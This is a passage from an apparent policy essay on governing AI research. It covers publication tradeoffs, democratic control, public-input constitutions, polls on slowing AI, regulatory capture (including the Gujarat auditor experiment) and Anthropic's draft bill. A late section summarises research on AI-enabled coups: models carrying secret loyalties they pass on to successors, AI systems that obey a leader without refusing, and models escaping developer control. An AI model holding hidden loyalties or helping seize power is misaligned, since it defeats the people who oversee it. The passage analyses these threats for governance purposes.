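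Safety is hardest to separate from capability in training methods. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people's ratings of a model's answers guide its training. Researchers developed the method partly to make AI follow human intentions, and it then helped make chatbots useful enough to sell. A developer that publishes a better way to make models follow instructions will usually help its rivals build better products.

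Safety tests are easier to share, but other developers can optimize for a published test, and if they train on its questions, the scores become much less informative. Evaluators can publish their methods and results while keeping the questions private, but then others can't fully repeat the test, so some of the benefit of openness is lost.

The Firefox experiment shows that even a security fix can help attackers, because it reveals the weakness before all users have installed the update. A developer can reduce the danger by delivering updates faster, or by waiting to publish the details until most users have updated. Similarly, a company reporting an incident can promptly describe what its agents did, how it found out and what harm they caused, but leave out the exact weakness until everyone affected has fixed it.

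Some safety research requires access to a model's weights, but publishing the weights also releases the model's capabilities. A developer could instead let vetted researchers study the model on the developer's own computers. This would preserve most of the scientific benefit if the researchers had real freedom to publish, but academics in poorer countries might never pass the vetting, and the developer would still decide what researchers could see.

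Safety and capability can therefore be separated fairly well for incident reports and test results, less well for training methods and hardly at all for weights. Selective openness also reduces the concentration of power less than LAION or LeCun would like, because the most capable systems stay with the companies that built them and profit from withholding them. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute believes that many of these companies' safety concerns are genuine, but he told Tom's Hardware that cheaper rivals leave the companies commercially vulnerable. If the companies alone decide what is too dangerous to publish, outsiders will find it hard to tell whether they are withholding work out of caution or self-interest.

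## What fair and democratic control of AI research would involve

Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 74 per cent of American adults had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, the people who now decide what those companies build and publish. People who want research to continue under good governance usually reply that control of that research should be fair and democratic. Hardly anyone objects to this, partly because the phrase means little until somebody specifies what would violate it.

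### From two words to five requirements

Control of AI research is democratic if the people whom AI affects, or their representatives, can set limits on developers, see how those limits work in practice and remove whoever applies them badly. It is fair if countries without a frontier developer have a voice, and if the few companies that build the systems do not decide alone who benefits, who bears the risks and who gets access.

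| Requirement | Question to ask | A sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Setting limits | Can the public's representatives forbid a training run or release that a developer wants? | The developer asks for advice and may ignore it |
| Seeing how limits work | Can outsiders find out what a developer is training and whether it kept to the rules? | The developer chooses what to report |
| Removing those in charge | Can voters or a parliament replace the people who apply the rules? | The developer appoints its own overseers |
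| Sharing gains, risks and access | Does anyone besides the developers decide who pays for harm and who may use the best models? | Prices and company policy settle both |
| A voice for other countries | Do countries without a frontier developer have a vote on rules that bind the developers? | They may attend and speak, but nothing follows |

The requirements of fairness and democracy can conflict. Voters can remove their own government, but foreigners who face the same dangers have no vote. The all-affected principle in democratic theory holds that these foreigners should have a say. Their claim is stronger when a country decides to continue AI research than when it decides to stop, because continuing may expose everyone to a catastrophe, while stopping mainly deprives others of some of the benefits.

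Independence from politicians can also conflict with the power to remove officials. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei wants the American government to regulate AI roughly as it regulates aircraft, with safeguards against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. The better such safeguards work, the harder it is for voters to change an agency's course. Democracies usually compromise by letting parliament set and revise the limits while officials apply them to individual cases without interference.

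### Parliaments and citizens' assemblies

Legislation is the main way the public can compel a developer to do anything. Amodei writes that Anthropic supported laws in California, New York and Illinois that deal mostly with transparency. The company wanted developers to disclose their safety procedures and tests and to report serious incidents. He now proposes that outside experts test every model above a compute threshold for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The government could block a model that failed.

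That proposal would let elected representatives set limits mainly on the release of models. A developer could still train a dangerous model and use it internally, where it might help build the next one. Democratic control of research would have to begin earlier, for example by requiring developers to get permission before the largest training runs.

A citizens' assembly is a way to find out what people want once they have had time to think. Organisers invite residents at random, then use quotas to choose among the volunteers so that the group resembles the population. If 60 members were chosen purely by chance, a minority making up 2 per cent of the population would have a 30 per cent chance of having no member. Members hear experts and campaigners, question them, discuss the matter in small groups and vote on recommendations.

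Belgium convened an assembly of about this size in 2024, when it held the presidency of the Council of the European Union. Sixty randomly chosen residents spent several weekends discussing what part AI should play in Europe. As is typical, their recommendations were not binding. The influence of such an assembly depends on how politicians respond. In 2018, Ireland held a referendum on its assembly's proposal to legalise abortion, and two-thirds of voters approved the change. In France, President Macron promised to pass on the proposals of a climate assembly "without filter", but the government then weakened many of them. An assembly on AI would therefore have more influence if parliament promised beforehand to vote on its proposals or put them to a referendum.

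### The 2023 experiment with a public constitution

Companies have also asked the public directly how models should behave. Anthropic trains its models with a constitution, a written set of principles for their conduct. In 2023 it worked with the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, to see what would happen if members of the public supplied the principles. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) describes the experiment.

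About 1,000 American adults, chosen to be roughly representative, took part through Polis, an online platform. Participants could agree with, disagree with or pass on short statements about how an AI should behave, or add their own. They produced 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Software then sorted the participants into two groups whose members tended to vote alike, and the organisers favoured statements that were popular in both.

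Polis ranks statements by multiplying the groups' levels of agreement, so a large group cannot simply outvote a smaller one. Suppose one group has 700 members and the other 300. A statement backed by 90 per cent of the large group and 40 per cent of the small one has 75 per cent support overall, but scores only 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36. A statement with 70 per cent support in each group scores 0.49 and ranks higher, although fewer people agree with it.

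Four people, two from each organisation, then turned the statements into principles. According to *C3AI* (2025), they grouped and rewrote the statements by hand. This gave them considerable influence, since a small change of wording can alter what a principle requires. About half of the finished text overlapped with Anthropic's own constitution. It put more weight on impartiality and on accessibility for people with disabilities, and its principles more often described what the model should do than what it should avoid.

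Anthropic trained two similar models, one on each constitution. In this kind of training, a model picks which of two answers better fits a principle, and its choices guide further training. The two models did equally well on tests of language and mathematics and reflected similar political views, and people found them about equally helpful and harmless. The model trained on the public constitution showed less bias on all nine social dimensions tested, including disability and physical appearance.

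Public input did not make the model less capable, and it improved some of its behaviour. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), a legal paper, describes the process as a way towards more participatory AI, but objects that it still involves a kind of majority rule. Scoring by groups only partly answers that objection, because it protects a minority large and distinctive enough to form its own group, but a small minority spread across both groups can still lose every vote.

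It is also unclear how closely a model follows any single principle. *C3AI* notes that nobody had tested this before, and its own tests found that models followed prohibitions better than positive instructions. If that holds more widely, models will be worse at following the positive instructions that the public preferred to write.

The experiment's effect on Anthropic's products was small. In 2024 the company took a principle on disability rights from the public text and added it to the constitution of its Claude 3 models. In January 2026 it published a new and much longer constitution, which its own staff wrote with comments from outside experts. OpenAI gave ten teams $100,000 each in 2023 to test methods of public input. In 2025 it asked about 1,000 people around the world to judge its models' answers, and it changed some of its rules for model behaviour in response.

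*Chain of Alignment* (2024) proposes that members of the public choose the aims and experts write the detailed rules that serve them. In a trial on conversations about mental health, the method produced aims that about 96 per cent of Americans supported, and a scoring system based on the experts' rules rated answers much as human experts did. This division of work suits technical subjects, because people can say what they want from a model without knowing how to get it. But near-unanimous support is easier to find for kind and accurate advice than for a limit on research that would cost some people money.

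All of these projects asked how a model should behave, after a company had already decided to build it. The participants had no say in whether or how soon Anthropic should train a more capable successor, and the company was free to ignore their answers. The same method could be used to ask whether and when to train a model, but only a law or a binding contract could oblige a developer to respect the result.

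### A voice for countries without frontier developers

Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) found that 51 per cent of Americans expected AI to widen the gap between rich and poor countries, while only 7 per cent expected it to narrow it. The gap in influence over AI is already wide. Kumari warns that other countries may have to live within systems shaped by decisions they did not make. The new US chip licences for Malaysia, Brazil and others are one such decision.

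The United Nations has begun to give these countries a forum. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and a global dialogue on how to govern it. Both cover only non-military AI. The panel has 40 members, who serve as individuals, and no more than two may come from the same country. They assess the evidence in a yearly report but may not prescribe policy. The dialogue brings together governments, companies, researchers and campaigners. The Assembly scheduled the dialogue's first two meetings for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027.

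A shared account of the evidence could help countries that cannot afford their own AI institutes, and it could bring governments' private estimates of the danger closer together. Countries can express their views through these bodies, but neither body can limit what a developer trains. The United States opposes giving them more power. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the Security Council in September 2025 that his government rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI".

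In July 2025 China made a rival offer when Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, with headquarters provisionally in Shanghai. He said that AI could become an exclusive game for a few countries and companies, and he offered to share Chinese experience and products, especially with developing countries. The proposal addresses access to AI, which many poorer governments care about more than limits on frontier AI. It would give them a say over research only if members could outvote China and Chinese developers had to follow the organization's decisions.

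Even a treaty to prevent superintelligence could fall short of fair and democratic control. Starting with the United States and China, as the MIRI draft does, is practical, but it leaves most of humanity waiting for those two governments to admit other members. Some of the excluded countries have the means to bargain for a larger say. The Netherlands, for example, is home to the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips.

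### What people say about slowing down

In many polls, most Americans say AI is developing too fast. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports an AP-NORC survey of 2,140 adults from late September 2026, in which 64 per cent said AI was developing too quickly and 8 per cent said too slowly. The share who said too quickly was 76 per cent among Democrats and 54 per cent among Republicans.

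Support for a stop depends heavily on the choices a pollster offers. When Quinnipiac gave people four options, 30 per cent said companies should "stop developing powerful AI systems until their safety can be evaluated", and 47 per cent preferred a slowdown. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that very few people supported the more drastic proposal of stopping AI completely. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which organised the pause letter, found just under two-thirds in favour of an immediate pause until developers had proved AI safe. People can support a pause when asked about it alone and still choose a slowdown when given that option too.

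The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) surveyed 1,007 likely voters about a ban on AI systems more powerful than today's until research proves them safe. Respondents preferred the ban to no regulation by 63 per cent to 17, but preferred mandatory safety standards to the ban by 66 to 21. Both sides could therefore quote a majority from the same survey. The institute favours a cautious approach to AI and drew its sample from volunteers on web panels, so the sizes of these majorities are less certain than the contrast between them.

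The harder question is whether people would support slowing down if other countries did not. Several polls come close to asking this. Gallup asked people to choose between safety rules and speed, and *Fox News Poll* (Balara, 2025) reports a poll that offered a choice between caution and staying ahead of countries like China. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) describes a Change Research survey of 2,702 registered voters. A Politico poll in September 2026 also raised the possibility of falling behind, according to *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026), and *Poll* (Blaze Media, 2026) gives its figures. An older survey by America's New Majority Project asked the same people before and after raising the prospect of Chinese dominance.

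| Source | The choice, in outline | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gallup | Keep safety rules even if AI develops more slowly, or develop it faster with fewer rules | 80% to 9% |
| Balara | Develop AI carefully, or advance rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China | About 80% to 20% |
| Swartz | Stricter rules even if China may take the lead, or looser rules | A majority for stricter rules |
| Blaze Media | Pause to reduce the risks, or continue | 48% to 31%, the rest unsure |
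| America's New Majority Project | Limit American AI, or develop it as fast as possible, after considering Chinese dominance | 50% to 33% |

These questions mention that America may lose its lead, but not that China will carry on whatever America does. Respondents who think the loss is unlikely can therefore choose safety with no apparent sacrifice. Many people also misjudge where the race stands. Pew found that 36 per cent of Americans think China is ahead in AI and only 12 per cent think America is, so many respondents saw no lead to give up.

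The same public also wants America to compete. Gallup found that 79 per cent think it important for the country to have more advanced AI than others, and CBS News reports that most people want the country to develop AI faster than China. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* reports similar views. Mentioning the Chinese threat in the older survey increased support for the fastest possible development from 19 to 33 per cent, so the argument that others will continue persuades some people. In the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), Stephanie Stewart, a teacher in Utah, rejects the reasoning that "they're doing it, so we have to do it".

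The polls suggest that most Americans would accept a slower pace and some risk to their country's lead, but they do not establish that a majority would accept a long stop if China ignored it.

### When voters choose to stop

Good governance can lead to a decision to stop. In 1978 Austrians voted by a margin of less than one percentage point not to open a completed nuclear power station, and it never produced electricity. In 2005 Swiss voters imposed a five-year moratorium on growing genetically modified crops, which parliament has since extended several times. Neighbouring countries kept using nuclear power, and farmers elsewhere kept planting the crops. Both votes restricted the use of a technology, not research on it, but they show that a democracy can choose restraint knowing that others will continue.

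Anyone who says that AI research should continue under democratic control has to accept that voters might end it. A person who would overrule that decision puts continuing the research ahead of democratic control. Campaigners for a ban would likewise have to accept a vote to continue.

Defenders of continued research can answer that if one democracy stops, undemocratic states might take the lead, leaving AI research under less democratic control than before. How serious this risk is depends on how far ahead that democracy is and how much the countries behind it rely on its work. The argument is worth putting to voters before they decide, but it does not justify taking the decision away from them, since governments have always had to consider foreign rivals when setting limits at home.

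### Publics that disagree

Democratic control within each country would not produce one policy for the world. Comparable figures from many countries are scarce, but Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023) cites a KPMG study of 17 countries in which 71 per cent of people thought AI needed regulation. Confidence in government to regulate it ranged from 45 per cent in Britain and 49 per cent in the United States to 70 per cent in India and 86 per cent in China. Chinese respondents may have hesitated to criticise their government, and people who trust regulators do not necessarily want AI development to slow down. Still, people who agree that AI needs rules may disagree widely about who should write them.

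Americans are divided on whether to work with other countries on AI rules. Fox News (2026) found that 51 per cent of voters wanted the US to coordinate with other countries and 49 per cent wanted it to act independently. Six in ten Democrats favoured coordination, while six in ten Republicans favoured acting independently. The AI Policy Institute found more support for coordinating with allies on standards, by 55 per cent to 26.

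One reply is to start with limits that nearly every public would accept. In September 2025 more than 200 politicians and scientists asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on "red lines", uses and behaviours of AI that no country would allow. Their examples included systems that copy themselves without permission and the use of AI to design biological weapons. Countries that disagree about the pace of research could still agree on these limits, just as the organisers of the 2023 experiment looked for statements that both groups supported. Trump's opposition to global rules makes the deadline hard to meet. Red lines also would not settle how fast AI should advance, which is the question publics and governments disagree on most.

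### Legislatures that move more slowly than AI

Amodei observes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that Congress can take several years to act. In four years, AI models went from barely being able to write a line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. A law written for today's models may therefore take effect after they are obsolete, and a law that tries to anticipate future models may address the wrong dangers.

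A legislature can partly address the slowness of lawmaking by setting the aims and letting an agency adjust the details. Time quotes Daniel Colson, who runs the AI Policy Institute, as saying that the slowness of Congress had increased interest in delegating authority this way. But in 2024 the Supreme Court ended judges' practice of deferring to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. American agencies can still regulate AI if Congress clearly gives them the power, but they must wait for it to pass at least one good law.

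That law could also prepare for dangers that have not appeared yet. Amodei wants to prepare now for a faster response later. Legislators could, for instance, set stricter limits that apply once tests show that a model can carry out a serious cyberattack unaided. They would then have made the democratic decision before the emergency, although someone would still have to judge whether a model had that ability.

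Slowing AI down would also give legislatures more time, but the waiting periods Amodei proposes would probably gain them only a few months.

The default rule determines what AI developers can do while a legislature is undecided. If they may train any model the law does not forbid, they can carry on during the delay. If they need permission to train models above a certain size, they have to wait before training those models, which gives companies that want to proceed a reason to help the legislature reach a decision. But a permission rule would also hold up useful and safe models if the legislature could not agree. In choosing a default, the legislature decides whether it would rather risk allowing harmful models or delaying safe ones, and voters can hold it responsible for that choice.

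## Keeping oversight free of capture and corruption

Once a legislature has set limits, officials and inspectors must apply them to companies that could gain billions from a lenient decision. In 1971 the economist George Stigler described how a regulator can come to serve the companies it regulates instead of the public. Economists call this regulatory capture, and it can happen without anyone breaking the law. It is a problem for both sides of the AI debate, because good governance and a lasting stop both need inspectors who report what they find and officials who act on it.

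### How oversight fails

Bribery is the crudest way to capture a regulator. According to Third Bit's *Regulatory Capture* (2026), a federal investigation found that the Minerals Management Service, which oversaw American offshore drilling, had accepted meals, gifts and sometimes illegal payments from the companies it regulated. The government broke up the agency after the Deepwater Horizon platform exploded in 2010 and killed 11 workers.

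Regulators also defer to companies that know more than they do. The American aviation regulator let Boeing employees do much of the certification work on the 737 Max. One of the planes crashed in 2018 and another in 2019. EconoTimes' *Big AI wants to slow down AI research* (2026) says that pressure to catch up with Airbus led Boeing to hide the aircraft's limitations.

AI regulators would start from a weaker position. The Dossier's *The Federal AI Moat* is a partisan attack on mandatory audits, but it is probably right that most people able to evaluate a frontier model work for the developers or for institutions they fund. An evaluator who hopes to join a developer next year has a reason not to annoy it. The essay *reverse regulatory capture*, on the forum LessWrong, adds that AI experts are concentrated in a few places, and that social ties have more influence under vague standards than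 under fixed rules.

Large companies can also benefit from rules that burden everyone. In 2018, Mark Zuckerberg admitted that a company as large as Facebook had the resources to comply with new rules but a smaller one might not, according to Reason's *The Age of Stupid—and Self-Serving—AI Regulation Is Here!* (2026). If compliance costs $5 million a year, it takes 0.01 per cent of a large company's $50 billion revenue, but half of a start-up's $10 million revenue.

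| How oversight fails | Effect on open research under governance | Effect on restraint |
|---|---|---|
| Bribery | Officials approve a dangerous release that nobody can take back | One developer buys an exemption and works on while its rivals wait |
| Shared expertise and job moves | Evaluators accept developers' claims about what is too sensitive to publish | Inspectors accept a developer's claim that forbidden training is safety work |
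| Political money | Legislators weaken the duties to test and publish | Legislators end a pause early or starve the inspectors of funds |
| Rules written by incumbents | Fixed costs drive out universities and small open developers | Limits hold back followers and let leaders keep what they have |
| Auditors paid by those they audit | The public relies on false test results | Other parties believe that a stop is holding when it is not |
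| Officials who entrench themselves | The government keeps the best systems and their methods to itself | A secret state project continues after everyone else has stopped |

An exemption obtained through corruption is worth more when research is restricted than when it is open, because its holder can work at the frontier without competitors. Open research also lets outsiders repeat a test on a published model and expose a false report. An international agreement protects against corruption in a different way, since inspectors from a rival country have little reason to be lenient.

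### Fukushima

Japan had a free press, competitive elections and skilled engineers when a tsunami flooded the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in March 2011, cutting off its power and causing three meltdowns. Parliament appointed an independent commission, which in July 2012 called the accident "profoundly manmade" and blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and the plant's owner, TEPCO. The commission found that the regulators and TEPCO had known since 2006 that a tsunami could cut all power to the site, but the regulators did not force the company to act.

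Japan's main nuclear safety regulator was part of the ministry that promoted nuclear power, and it depended on the industry for much of its knowledge. An official who demanded expensive changes would have been working against the ministry's policy. In 2012, Japan replaced the regulator with one outside that ministry and restricted the new regulator's staff from moving back to ministries that promote nuclear power.

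The United States could repeat the original arrangement with AI. Its centre for AI standards is part of the Commerce Department, whose purpose is to help American industry, and the main proposals in Congress would make that department responsible for oversight.

### An experiment with auditors in Gujarat

Regulators in many fields rely on private auditors whom the audited company chooses and pays. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested an alternative with the pollution regulator in Gujarat, India. Since 1996, factories there with high pollution potential had been required to hire auditors, who visited three times a year to measure emissions.

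The old rules barred firms from auditing the same factory for more than three years in a row, and auditors could lose their licences for filing false reports. Yet factories paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit that cost roughly 40,000 to do properly, which suggests that many auditors skipped some measurements.

The experiment covered 473 factories in two industrial regions. The researchers randomly assigned about half of them to a new system in 2009 and 2010.

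| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of auditor | The factory chose | The researchers assigned one at random |
| Payment | The factory paid a price it had agreed | A central fund paid a flat 45,000 rupees |
| Checks | Very few | Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of readings, unannounced |
| Reward for accuracy | None | In the second year, pay ranged from 35,000 to 52,500 rupees depending on accuracy |

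Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of factories exceeded the limit for particles in smoke, while independent checks found that 59 per cent did. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, where they looked plausible and attracted little attention. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported 29 per cent of readings as within the limits. The new system cut this to roughly 5 per cent. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement came from better incentives rather than from hiring more honest firms.

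Pollution fell too, mostly in waste water, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary). The estimate drops to between 0.11 and 0.14 when a few extreme readings are given less weight. Nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest factories, and the share of readings within the limits hardly changed. Duflo and colleagues explain that the regulator kept its harshest penalties for the worst offenders, so accurate reports changed what factories did mainly where a serious penalty was likely.

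The researchers introduced the changes together, so they cannot say how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when auditors' pay began to depend on accuracy, which suggests that this change helped. The researchers also argue that the changes depend on one another. If factories could still choose their auditors, auditors would still profit from a reputation for leniency, and if nobody repeated the readings, a factory could bribe the auditor it was assigned.

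### Lobbying and election money

AI companies have been spending more to influence the American government. Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026) reports that from July to September 2026 Nvidia declared $2.15 million in federal lobbying, Anthropic $2.11 million and OpenAI $1.53 million, each a record for the company. The Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, put the total at $7.5 million, but the companies use different accounting methods. These sums are not unusual for the technology industry, where Google regularly spends more than $3 million a quarter, according to UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia set US lobbying spending records* (2026).

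The companies also spend far more on elections than on lobbying. PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026) puts Anthropic's lobbying spending in the first half of 2026 at $3.53 million, which brings its nine-month total to $5.64 million. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave half of the $80 million raised by Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour stricter AI rules. That $40 million is about seven times Anthropic's nine-month lobbying spending. A rival group, Leading the Future, wants lighter regulation, and its donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz.

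Public First spent more than $63 million on the November 2026 midterm elections and Leading the Future spent at least $54 million, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026). Of the congressional candidates they backed, 10 of Public First's 17 won, as did 41 of Leading the Future's 48. Leading the Future's success rate was higher partly because many of its candidates were in safe seats.

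Heavy spending did not reliably win elections. Alex Bores, who had written New York's AI law, lost his primary even though Public First spent $15 million to help him and Leading the Future spent $8 million against him. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that Elon Musk spent about $224 million supporting Republicans in Texas, where Democrats won nearly all the statewide races. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) cites an analysis in The Intercept, published days before the vote, which found that only 5 per cent of the two networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. The networks held back once they saw how unpopular the industry was.

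Donations may still influence how legislators write technical rules that few voters follow. Some members of the new Congress who will vote on audits of Anthropic won with help from a group that Anthropic funds, and others won with help from people who own much of its competition. Voters cannot always see who is paying. HR NEWS reports that a non-profit arm of Leading the Future can run issue advertisements without naming its donors.

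### The charge that safety rules are themselves capture

In October 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*, 2025). In September 2026 he added that METR, the evaluator Amodei had named as a model, was not independent because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) supports him by citing the Civil Aeronautics Board, which in 40 years never let a new airline join the main American carriers.

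Critics repeated the charge after Amodei's November essay. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) argues that his proposed rules would rely on institutions controlled by Anthropic, its investors and its founders' friends and relatives. Some of the ties are real. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* notes that Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charitable funder Open Philanthropy, works at Anthropic and is married to its president, who is Amodei's sister. It adds that Open Philanthropy has helped to fund METR, which claims to take no money from AI companies. These ties are a good reason to let somebody other than Anthropic choose the evaluators, but they do not show that METR has been lenient or that Anthropic controls it.

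The economist Alex Tabarrok replied to the capture charge in September. He argued, according to UA.News's summary, that real capture takes years and happens mostly behind closed doors, while the debate about AI rules is taking place in front of a wary public. Cowen (2026), in *The correct model of AI CEO behavior*, agrees that the usual theory does not fit. He thinks Amodei, Altman and Musk each sincerely believe the world would be best served if their own company won. On that view they are less cynical than Sacks suggests, but such a belief could still lead a chief executive to favour rules that help his company.

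The details of a proposal are better evidence of regulatory capture than its author's motives. Amodei told critics in August that whether regulation leads to capture depends on its content, and that Anthropic tries to "disadvantage (slow down) frontier AI companies", according to Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026). His November proposals partly support this, since they would let states set stricter rules and leave companies liable for the harm they cause. Townhall had criticized his September essay for not mentioning liability, which costs a company more as its products do more harm, whereas an audit costs a large company little. But tighter chip controls would hurt Anthropic's Chinese competitors, and according to EconoTimes, a voluntary slowdown could help the leading companies avoid harsher legislation.

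Companies can also capture policy by preventing rules. Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 experts for *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, and the experts' main worries included weak AI regulation and no regulation at all. If Anthropic's support for audits is suspect because it may profit from them, investors' spending against audits is also suspect, because they may profit from blocking them.

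### Anthropic's draft bill

In October 2026 the public learned that Anthropic had privately given congressional offices a draft bill. Politico obtained the text, and Semafor later reported that one of the company's top lobbyists had promised to revise it. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* describes the bill's main terms. Independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and periodically assess developers. Evaluators who found an imminent danger would have to tell the department within 72 hours. The department could then ask a federal judge to suspend the model, but no other agency could halt it.

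A judge could act only on a foreseeable, imminent risk that a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control would kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) objects that this excludes smaller disasters. The Gujarat results strengthen this objection. If the government can act only against extreme risks, developers have little reason to respond to an evaluator who finds a lesser one.

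The draft would also let developers pay their evaluators, as long as the pay did not depend on the result. This rules out the most obvious abuse, but an evaluator could still lose its next contract by writing a harsh report. Evaluators hired for longer periods would have less to fear, and Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI credits the draft with employing them continuously. A rival House draft has a similar weakness. It would require large developers to hire licensed auditors every six months, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).

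Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the draft turned published ideas into legal language and did not include everything the company wanted. He promised to revise the part that would override state laws, as Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. The episode weakens Tabarrok's argument because a company was helping to write its own rules out of public view. But it also supports his argument, since the company promised a revision within days of the leak.

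### Officials who use AI to entrench themselves

A regulator strong enough to resist companies may itself become dangerous. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that a small group could use advanced AI to seize power, even in an established democracy. Coup leaders have always needed soldiers and officials to cooperate, and many coups have failed because too few did. AI systems could do much of the work of those soldiers and officials without refusing.

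Davidson and his co-authors describe three ways AI could enable a coup. A head of state could replace officials and soldiers with AI systems that obey him personally. Someone at an AI developer could give a model a secret loyalty, which it might pass on to later models it helps build. Or a few people could keep the most powerful systems to themselves and use them to plan, hack or design weapons. To prevent this, they recommend that developers make models refuse to help with a coup, that outsiders check models for hidden loyalties, and that several independent bodies have access to the best systems.

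Open research would help with the last two of these, since more people could examine models and monopolising them would be harder. A regime that restricts research is more vulnerable to capture, because one government or international project may control who is allowed to continue. Inspectors would need access to the state's own laboratories as well as private ones.

The power to shut down models is also open to abuse. Anthropic's draft gives officials less of this power than the competing FRONTIER Act does. In *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz reports that Bullock calls the draft weaker for that reason, but adds that emergency powers are among the easiest for a president to turn against a company he dislikes. Anthropic has reason to worry about this, since CNA reports that the Trump administration banned it from the Pentagon in February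 2026 and in June made it suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks. Requiring a judge's approval makes such a power harder to misuse, but could delay action by hours or days in a real emergency. One compromise would let officials act at once but require a judge to review the order within a few days.

### Remedies and their weak points

A government could copy the Gujarat system by charging developers a levy, using it to pay evaluators, and assigning evaluators to developers at random. Random assignment works best with many evaluators. The Gujarat experiment had between 34 and 42 audit firms, but only a handful of organisations can evaluate a frontier model. Lobbyists could also persuade a legislature that controls the fund to cut it, so the law should set the levy by a formula.

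Repeat checks would need to be more frequent for AI. If each reading has a 20 per cent chance of being checked, an auditor who falsifies ten readings has only an 11 per cent chance of escaping notice, but an evaluator who writes a single false report would have an 80 per cent chance. There are few frontier models, so a regulator could have a second team repeat every important test. The results would be harder to compare than smoke readings, because two competent teams can disagree about what a model can do.

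Embedded evaluators could see problems that arise between formal tests, such as an unreported incident or a training run that breaks the rules. Amodei compares them to bank supervisors, who work alongside a bank's staff. A 2009 review commissioned by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York found that its supervisors were too deferential to the banks, and embedded evaluators could face the same problem. Rotating them between companies would weaken their loyalty to any one company, though each newcomer would need time to learn how a company works.

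Amodei says Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators. They still lack the full access they were promised, and Mowshowitz thinks trade secrets are part of the reason. The American Conservative reports that Anthropic is paying the consultancy Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator. If so, Accenture has a lot to lose by offending its client, which is the problem that central payment solved in Gujarat.

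Cooling-off periods, during which former officials may not work for companies they oversaw, give officials less reason to be lenient. Senior American bank examiners have to wait a year before joining a bank they have examined. AI changes quickly, so a similar rule would be a sacrifice for evaluators and could discourage the best candidates from applying. The government could pay people during the waiting period and forbid evaluators to own developers' shares. Even then, few public bodies could match the pay at a frontier developer.

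Whistleblowers can expose what a company hides from its evaluators. Both Anthropic's draft and the House draft would protect them. But employees who own valuable shares risk more than their salary by speaking out, so the law would also have to protect those shares. Critics may also attack whistleblowers and ignore their claims. After Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September, warning that the industry was gambling with people's lives, Townhall focused on his short time at the company and on who had paid for his scholarship. Whistleblowers also need somewhere else to report if the regulator has been captured, such as a parliamentary committee or, under a treaty, an international inspectorate.

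Publishing the evaluators' findings would let journalists, rival experts and voters notice when a regulator ignores those findings. Developers could abuse the exceptions for trade secrets and security, so someone else should decide what to remove. Published reports can also become a formality. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to comply with Californian law and keeps another as its real policy. He expects a less scrupulous company to find a required risk report easy to game. Evaluators could reduce that danger by comparing each report with the company's internal records and publishing the discrepancies. It would also help if they disclosed who paid them and where they had worked before.

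## Whether one country's rules work when others do not adopt them

Even honest evaluators and independent officials have power only over developers that their country's law can reach. People who want AI research to continue under good governance therefore face the same objection they raise against a stop. If one country's stop fails because others continue, a rule that slows that country's developers should also fail, in proportion to the delay it causes.

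### The objection applied to the remedy

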